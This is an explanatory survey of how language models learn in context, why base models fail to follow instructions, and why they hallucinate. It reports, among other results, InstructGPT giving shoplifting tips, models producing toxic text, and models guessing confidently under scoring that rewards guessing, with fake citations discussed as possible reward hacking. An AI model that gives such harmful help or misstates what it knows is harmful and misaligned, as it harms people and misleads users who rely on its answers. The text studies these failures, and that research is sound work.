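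The lower threshold depends on whether the network forms an induction head before it memorises the chains. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer when there are more. The circuit that first makes better predictions gets more weight in the output, which weakens the training signal to the other. With exactly 94 chains, otherwise identical networks either formed an induction head or memorised the chains, depending on the random seed. To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed down learning in the induction circuit, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

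The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. A simplified memorising circuit could handle a number of chains that grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector. Removing one layer from the final feedforward network cut that number tenfold, while extra capacity for coding the pairs made little difference. The main difficulty is apparently turning a task vector back into the right probabilities. Raventós and colleagues had found a similar change from memorising to generalising in regression. The two thresholds help explain why some researchers attributed this change to training speed and others to capacity.

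Gibson and colleagues also explain why induction heads form so suddenly. The model has to record each state's predecessor, and its second layer has to search those records. Each part is of little use without the other, so training makes slow progress at first. Small regularities in the data, such as a slight tendency to return to the state before last, strengthen both parts, and once both are strong enough, the loss drops sharply. Something similar may explain the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw in language models.

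These toy networks used task vectors mostly to memorise and induction heads to generalise. But the stripped-down circuit also learned to generalise without any induction head when its task vector was long enough and its training chains were varied enough. So large language models' reliance on function-vector heads doesn't show that they only recall memorised tasks. Nobody has yet traced a complete circuit of this kind in a large language model.

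Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, checked whether a result from a toy network also appeared in a language model. The toy network read several interleaved number sequences, each with its own marker, and had to resume a sequence when its marker came up again. It used one circuit to predict the first item after the marker and another for the rest, and it learned to predict the first item much later in training. Saved versions of the language model OLMo showed a similar gap on a few-shot translation task, where the model became good at predicting the second token of the answer before it could reliably produce the first.

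### Reading examples as gradient descent

A more ambitious theory is that the model trains itself on the examples as it reads them. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. According to the theory, a forward pass (one run of the network over a prompt) has the same effect as one or more of these steps, even though the parameters don't change.

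The best-known argument for this, by von Oswald and colleagues, is a construction for linear regression. In the simplest case, the prompt has N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, and the model to be fitted is y = wx. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error gives:

w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

Here η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is therefore:

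wx = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x)

An attention head can calculate this sum directly. If each key is xᵢ, each value is yᵢ and the query is x, the head scores each example as xᵢ × x, multiplies each value by its score and adds up the results.

Suppose the examples are 1→2 and 2→4, the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction is 6. The attention head gives the examples scores of 3 and 6, and its output is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6), which is also 6.

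The construction needs linear attention, which leaves out the rescaling that makes the attention weights add up to 1. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that one step of gradient descent is the best in-context method available to a single layer of linear attention.

A network that can imitate gradient descent does not necessarily learn to do so from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the studies supporting the gradient descent explanation do not show that language models learn this from text. Many of those studies trained networks on sequences of regression examples, the same kind of task used to test them, whereas language models train on varied text.

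The construction also requires parameters unlike those of real models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the parameters that produce queries and keys would have to be zero, but the real proportion is far lower. Another difficulty is that the factor η/N is built into the fixed parameters, although N, the number of examples, varies from prompt to prompt.

They also object that reordering the examples in a few-shot prompt can change the answer, while a step of gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Some versions of gradient descent process examples one at a time and do depend on order, but LLaMA-7B was considerably more sensitive to order when it read the examples in a prompt than when the researchers fine-tuned it on them with these methods.

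Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning by giving LLaMA-7B the same one to eight examples either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. The model's ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Prompting was usually more accurate. On one news-sorting task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

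These results are strong evidence that reading examples is not exactly equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the network updates a small model inside itself, because the researchers could test only a few of the places where such a model might be. The researchers regard the question as open.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a weaker equivalence that doesn't depend on linear attention. Let a be the attention output for a token without the examples, and a′ the output with them. The feedforward network begins by multiplying this output by a matrix of parameters, W. The examples then have the same effect as leaving them out and adding the following matrix to W:

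ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a equals Wa′, which is what the feedforward network would have received with the examples in the prompt. For instance, if W is 3 and the examples raise the attention output from 2 to 4, the result with the examples is 3 × 4 = 12. Without them, W + ΔW is 6, and the result is 6 × 2 = 12. For full transformer blocks, the proof also needs a change to a second set of parameters.

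The equivalence holds for any prompt and almost any parameters, including those of an untrained network, so it is not by itself evidence that a model learns anything useful from examples. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to W can be written this way. ΔW also differs for each token, whereas fine-tuning produces one new set of parameters that the model uses for all inputs.

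With linear attention and suitably chosen parameters, their formula reduces to exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples. They also found that the implied changes in a trained transformer closely resembled those from actual fine-tuning, though this transformer had been trained only on linear regression.

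## Why predicting text differs from following instructions

Training builds the circuits described above only because they lower the next-token loss. A model can achieve a very low loss and still be of little use to the person prompting it, because the text most likely to follow a request is often not what that person wants.

### Likely text and wanted text

Suppose a question on a web page is followed by another question 40% of the time, a right answer 30%, a wrong answer 20% and a joke 10%. A model that predicts this text perfectly assigns these same probabilities to the continuations. If a program samples from them, the model answers correctly 30% of the time. If the program always picks the most probable continuation, the model always writes another question and never answers.

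More training on the same pages would not make the model a better assistant. If each continuation counts as a single token, the perfect predictor's average loss is 1.28. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 97% and the other three continuations 1% each would be a far better assistant, but its loss on these pages would be 3.23, so next-token training would push the probability of the right answer back towards 30%.

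Examples in the prompt can raise the figure by changing what kind of page the prompt resembles. Suppose the invented proportions come from three kinds of page:

- Lists of questions make up 40% of pages and contain no answers.
- Reference pages make up 20%. Their answers are right 90% of the time and wrong 10%.
- Forums make up 40%. Their replies are right 30% of the time, wrong 45% and jokes 25%.

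One question paired with its correct answer rules out the lists and is three times as likely on a reference page as on a forum, so the probability of a reference page rises from 20% to 60%. The same Bayesian calculation gives the rest of the table.

| What comes after the new question | No examples | One right answer in the prompt | Three right answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another question | 40% | 0% | 0% |
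| Right answer | 30% | 66% | 86% |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| Joke | 10% | 10% | 2% |

In all three columns, the model's objective is still to predict web pages, and the examples only narrow down which ones. Adding more examples cannot raise the share of right answers above 90%, because no kind of page in the training text has a higher share.

### Continued requests and ignored constraints

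Ouyang and colleagues published several outputs from the largest GPT-3 model that look like text from the wrong kind of document. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story requests in French. Another prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote three new definitions, each followed by "Use the word in a sentence", as a vocabulary worksheet might.

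GPT-3 also ignored constraints. One prompt asked for two bullet points about the job market, one on a positive trend and one on a negative one, with rules for hyphens, capitals and full stops. A news article followed, and GPT-3 wrote three more paragraphs of news with no bullet points. Another prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The recipe broke off just before the baking, and GPT-3 supplied the oven temperature and time. Both prompts put the instruction first and the document second, so the most natural continuation was more of the document.

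The layout of a prompt can also make an answer likely. When a news article ended with three numbered questions, GPT-3 wrote three numbered answers, although the first was wrong. When a piece of code ended with the word "Description:", it described the code. When asked what a list in another piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one, though it answered the question in about half of its other attempts. Ouyang and colleagues chose many of these prompts to illustrate particular behaviours, so the outputs show ways GPT-3 can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

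*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often newer base models answer a question at all. When the prompt contained only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the models tested. The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often when the researchers put a template, a fixed piece of text, around the question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. All these models learned by next-token prediction, so the difference probably comes from their training text. Qwen2.5's may have included many questions paired with answers. In the invented case, a perfect predictor would be a fairly good assistant if right answers followed 95% of questions.

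### Abusive text

A model trained to predict web text will also sometimes write abuse, because some of that text is abusive. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made the standard early measurement of this in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and used the first half as a prompt for the model to continue. An automatic detector, Perspective API, scored the text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning roughly how likely a rude or disrespectful comment is to drive people out of a discussion. They counted text that scored 0.5 or higher as toxic. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they took equal numbers from four bands of the scale. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic and 77,000 were not.

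Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. The CTRL model can write in the style of a chosen source, here general web text or Wikipedia.

| Model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web text | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 82% | 44% |

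These figures count a prompt if any of its 25 continuations was toxic, so they are higher than the rate for a single continuation. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, a chance of about 2.6% would be enough to produce GPT-2's 48%. The true average must be somewhat higher, since some prompts are riskier than others. The same detector rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text as toxic. One percentage is for continuations and the other for whole documents, but they suggest that GPT-2 was not wildly more abusive than its training text.

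Some harmless-looking prompts led every model to produce abuse. These prompts often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". The prompts were the first halves of sentences from the web, and the original second halves were more toxic on average, with a mean score of 0.38 compared with 0.29, so many of these sentences did continue with abuse.

Gehman and colleagues then gave GPT-2 more next-token training on different text. After training on non-toxic documents, it wrote something toxic for 23% of the non-toxic prompts, down from 48%. After training on toxic documents, the figure was 77%. The loss formula was the same both times, so the difference in results came from the text. The model trained on non-toxic documents still wrote something toxic for 59% of the toxic prompts. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced the figure for non-toxic prompts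 only to 43%.

The detector tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. It agreed with the researchers' judgements 80% of the time on a sample of 100 GPT-2 outputs. Researchers still use the prompts. For example, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) used 1,200 of the toxic ones to test reasoning models.

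Post-training reduces this kind of output but doesn't eliminate it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The base models tended to match the tone of the prompt, and the probability of a toxic reply to an offensive prompt sometimes exceeded 98%. The post-trained versions were less likely to give toxic replies, in some cases by more than 30%. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters still gave toxic replies to 34–40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups that the researchers used as a stress test.

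InstructGPT's results show that following instructions is a different goal from avoiding harm. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. Ouyang and colleagues also asked both models how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT gave practical tips, such as switching bar codes. GPT-3's response was safer because it didn't follow the instruction and instead listed unrelated questions, one of them about getting away with murder.

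### Prompting a base model into an assistant

If a base model already has the abilities an assistant needs, a good prompt might bring them out without any fine-tuning. OpenAI found it difficult to bring out GPT-3's abilities with prompts alone, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Other researchers have had more success with prompts.

The AI company Anthropic tried this early on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, before each request. The conversations were between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and two of the researchers wrote them without much planning. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, presumably because a character who is polite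 and careful in 14 conversations is likely to be careful in the next one.

The prompt worked best on large models. Without the prompt, toxicity rose with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, but larger models became less toxic with it. The prompt made small models worse at writing code but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. In about 6,000 comparisons, people somewhat preferred models given all 14 of the prompt's conversations to models given only one. That test doesn't measure the full effect of prompting, because it left out base models with no prompt, which would probably have lost the dialogue format.

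A prompt this long takes up room in every request. Askell and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models to give the same probabilities without the prompt as with it, a method they call context distillation. People preferred the prompted model to the fine-tuned one only about 53% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations in the prompt has a different effect. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, the model gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. Fine-tuning a model on that list makes it better at continuing a count, but doesn't make it likely to start a new text with 64.

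Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made a stronger case for prompting. They tested the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its original training, while post-training mostly teaches it a style. They had the post-trained Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token that the post-trained model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were often words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of the answer.

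This is good evidence that the base model knows the content. It is weaker evidence that the differences don't matter, because the base model always had the post-trained model's text to continue. About 8% of tokens were outside the base model's top three predictions, or about 20 tokens in a 250-token answer. A few tokens can determine everything that follows. In the invented case, a model that starts with the first word of an answer has already avoided writing another question.

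Lin and colleagues then built a prompt called URIAL from a description of a good assistant and three fixed examples. In each example, the answer acknowledges the question, lists the main points and ends with a friendly summary. One example asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy and other ways to handle the dispute. Two OpenAI models graded the answers to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, using a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

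| Model | Base, no examples | Base with URIAL | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt raised Llama 2 70B's safety score from 1.50 to 4.96. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning a strong base model may matter less than people had believed, though they still expected it to be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

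### A wider test

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues replied in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, an established test in which the model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows five of their nine pairs of models.

| Model | First reply: base with URIAL | First reply: post-trained | Second reply: base with URIAL | Second reply: post-trained |
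|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base model won on the first reply in only two of the nine pairs, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the same two models on which Lin and colleagues had reported a win. It lost on the second reply in every pair. The original result seems real, but it seems to depend on which post-trained models were used for comparison. The same caution applies to *RIDE* (2025), which reported that a base model with restyled examples beat its post-trained version on three datasets, because that model was also Mistral 7B v0.1.

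Part of URIAL's success came from how the program chose tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and lowered the probability of tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored about 6.6 on the first reply without any examples and 7.0 with URIAL. Post-trained models did about equally well under all the settings tried. A base model may therefore need carefully chosen settings as well as a carefully written prompt.

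Zhao and colleagues next added random examples from a high-quality dataset to the prompt. This raised the score for the first reply, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. One extra example, picked from 100 candidates for its effect on the MT-Bench score, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81. That is much closer to the post-trained model's 8.27, but the score is inflated because the examples were selected using the test itself. On a second test, the extra examples helped less consistently.

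They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on examples from the same dataset. For first replies from Mistral 7B, the two did about equally well with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving beyond that. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match it. So a prompt can be the better choice when there are only a few good answers to use as examples. For second replies, fine-tuning did better on both models, even though its training examples had no second replies either.

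### What a prompt can select and what it cannot supply

A prompt is good at selecting a style of answer. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral 7B did nearly as well with only the answers from URIAL's examples (6.94) as with both questions and answers (6.99). But when they matched each answer to the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04, well below the 6.52 that the model got with no examples. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm when the task was to choose from a few fixed options. When answers are open-ended, the model apparently copies the relation between question and answer as well as the style.

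The model also copies features of the examples that the prompt's author didn't intend. Second replies got worse as the number of single-reply examples grew, eventually falling below those of the base model with no prompt. Including examples with a follow-up question raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B's second reply from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the post-trained model's 7.73. The prompt's author has to anticipate each kind of situation, whereas fine-tuning carried over to follow-ups by itself.

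There is also a limit to how much a short prompt can specify. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured this by asking how long a program has to be to get a given score out of a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define the task's complexity as:

C(T at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses the model to score at least δ on T

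The program can contain a prompt, fine-tuning data or changes to the parameters, and its length in bits includes all of them, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared by the same measure. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the shortest that worked.

They tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and following instructions. Some programs of 151 kilobytes gave strong results, but base models usually needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. Post-trained models reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. URIAL's prompt, by comparison, is 671 words, or about 4 kilobytes. The results support the hypothesis in one sense, since the base models could reach high scores, but they also suggest that a few examples often contain too little information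 to produce those scores. There might still be a better short prompt that nobody has found.

Askell and colleagues expected a more basic limit. A prompt may only get the model to imitate some mixture of its training text. The 90% ceiling in the invented case is a simple version of this limit. Their own example was honesty. A prompted model may talk like an honest assistant and still imply that it can book a flight, because the helpful people in its training text could. Whoever writes the prompt can add that the model has no access to a booking system, but they have to know about that limitation and every other one that might come up.

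## How next-token training produces false statements

A model that predicted the invented web pages perfectly would give a wrong answer 20% of the time, because the pages contained wrong answers. Next-token training can therefore lead to false statements by teaching a model to copy mistakes that people commonly make. A model can also invent facts when its training text contains no mistakes. If it has never seen a person's date of birth, it may still supply one, because a sentence that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as true.

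### Copying common mistakes

The best-known test of whether language models copy people's mistakes is *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). They wrote its 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, so that some people would answer falsely. GPT-3 answered, for example, that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, and that all artificial intelligences follow the fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

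TruthfulQA calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is highly probable given the training text. GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it gave 14,812 as the answer to 1241 × 123. The right answer is 152,643, and GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough to get it. A model that predicts its training text better should get more multiplication problems right, but it should also produce more imitative falsehoods.

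The results in 2021 fitted this prediction. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Evasive answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, while 87% of the person's were. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model wrote "You smash a mirror", while the largest wrote that you would have seven years of bad luck.

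Lin, Hilton and Evans selected 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which made GPT-3 look somewhat worse than it was. But another family of models, not used to select the questions, showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The wording of the questions is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

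The trend has not lasted. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reported that scores now seem to rise with size even in base models, and that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. One possible reason is that the web also contains corrections of most popular myths, and larger models may be better at recognising when a question calls for one. Another is that the test and its answers have been online since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. Post-trained models still did much better than base models of similar general ability, so base models have probably learned more of the right answers than they give.

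Scores on the multiple-choice version call for some caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, which suggests that models had not been exploiting the flaw much. But the new version has a similar weakness, as *judging by the cover* found that six surface features, including an answer's length and number of negations, can help tell true answers from false ones.

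### Is this answer valid?

Imitative falsehoods depend on errors in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model would make false statements even if that text were free of errors. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

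A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", or by repeating documents from an error-free training text word for word. Either model would predict new text badly, so the researchers asked what follows if a model predicts well.

The main step in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is to compare writing an answer with the yes-or-no task of judging whether an answer is valid. The paper divides all the plausible answers to a question into valid ones and errors. For a question about someone's birthday, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and the errors are the other 364 dates, ignoring leap years. In the yes-or-no task, a classifier is given either a valid answer from the training text or a randomly chosen error, with equal probability, and has to say which it is.

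Any language model can serve as the classifier. An answer counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of errors, which is 1/364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the proportion of items that the model misclassifies in the is-it-valid task. Tossing a coin would give 0.5.
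- |V| is the number of valid answers, and |E| is the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to answers above the threshold and the share of the training text that those answers make up.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two possible mistakes in the task:

- **The model accepts an error.** It must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error comes up in the task with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model writes it more than twice as often as it comes up.
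- **The model rejects a valid answer.** If δ is small, the answers below the threshold have about the same total probability in the model as in the training text. Each valid one gets at most 1/|E| from the model, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. The rest of that probability must go to errors.

Suppose a model knows the birthdays of a fifth of the people it is asked about. For everyone else, it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold, and the model rejects the right date along with the wrong ones. Valid answers make up half of the items, so if the training text always gives a date, err_iiv is half of 80%, or 0.4. With a small allowance for miscalibration, δ = 0.02, the result is:

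err ≥ 2 × 0.4 − 2/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.77

The model must get at least 77% of the birthdays wrong. A direct count for this simple model gives almost 80%, so the bound is fairly tight here.

### Why the loss favours calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold, which next-token training tends to produce.

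Suppose answers above the threshold make up 60% of the training text, but the model gives them a total probability of only 50%. Multiplying their probabilities by 1.5 and rescaling everything so that it adds up to 1 would bring their total to 60%. This lowers the average loss by about 0.02 without teaching the model a single new fact. Kalai and colleagues show that this works in general. If s is the multiplier, then:

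δ = |d(loss)/ds| at s = 1

If δ is not zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This holds only if the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment, as large networks presumably are. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, are consistent with this argument. They show that the base model was well calibrated and that the model was less so after reinforcement learning.

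Calibration also explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to prevent false statements. Declining to answer is called abstention, and a calibrated base model abstains about as often as the people who wrote its training text did. They abstained when they themselves didn't know something, so their choices contain no information about which facts the model will fail to learn.

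### Facts that appear only once

The is-it-valid bound is hard to apply directly because nobody knows err_iiv for a real model. Kalai and colleagues therefore derive a version that requires only a count from the training data, using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then the probability that the next mention will be of someone whose birthday hasn't yet appeared is about 20%.

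The share of facts that appear exactly once is the singleton rate, sr. If the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern would let anyone work them out, then with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when the training data are very large. With fewer training examples, a correction for their number lowers this bound noticeably. With perfect calibration, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million.

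The argument concerns errors about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. It uses the singletons only to estimate how many such people there are, since a model could memorise every birthday it saw once. The training data contain no information about the unseen birthdays, so the proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats those dates as if they were chosen at random after training. Whatever the model has learned, its expected error rate on them in the is-it-valid task is therefore one half. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be much improved.

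Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the previous one alone, on lists of facts about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion of false statements rose in a roughly straight line from 0% to about 50%. The bound allows this slope of less than one because miscalibration also rose.

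They then fine-tuned four small language models on artificial biographies and deliberately made them less calibrated by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This supports the idea that calibration and false statements are linked. But repetition does not dependably reduce false statements. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

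Real facts are seldom as arbitrary as the theorem assumes. A surname gives some evidence about a person's nationality, and a graduation date about their age. The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that the training text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher when these last two assumptions are relaxed, but patterns that a model can learn would lower them.

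The singleton rate also doesn't explain some well-known errors. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times online, yet language models have often invented references. The researchers suggest that a network is less reliable than a database at storing titles. Other errors come from how text is split into tokens. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

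### How scoring rewards guessing

These theorems don't imply that assistants must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Such a program is poorly calibrated in their sense, and post-training can likewise move a language model away from calibration. The errors that remain after post-training therefore need another explanation. Fine-tuning on people's answers can teach a model to guess, but Kalai and colleagues focus on how developers test models.

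Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at a birthday is better than admitting ignorance. If each error costs L points, the average score for a guess with probability p of being right is:

p − (1 − p) × L

Guessing is worthwhile only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

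| Penalty for an error | Guess only if more than this sure | Average score for a guess that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing false statements gets 5 or 6.

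The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, was right 16.0% of the time and wrong only 20.8%, because it abstained on most questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher if a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one, and an abstention scores zero. Under that rule, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 points per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

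The link between such scores and the behaviour of finished models is plausible but indirect. Developers do not usually train a model on benchmark questions, but they use the results to choose training data, methods and which version to release. Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much these choices contribute to hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes without separating the two by experiment. The study tries to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs.

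### An experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests include their scoring rules in the question, as some school exams do. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. Without stated rules, no single policy is best, because the right amount of guessing depends on a penalty that isn't in the prompt.

To show how this changes incentives, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025 and tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. Each model answers every question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score per question with and without this check.

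| Model | Rules not stated, no penalty | Rules stated, no penalty | Rules stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions did not state the rules, the check reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the rules, the check improved every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

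When errors carry no penalty, however, the improvement comes from a different procedure. Abstaining has no benefit at that setting, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. This suggests that stated rules let a developer adapt the method to the penalty, but not that the same method works best at every penalty.

Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a penalty of one point per error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question did not state the penalty and 0.22 when it did. The models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

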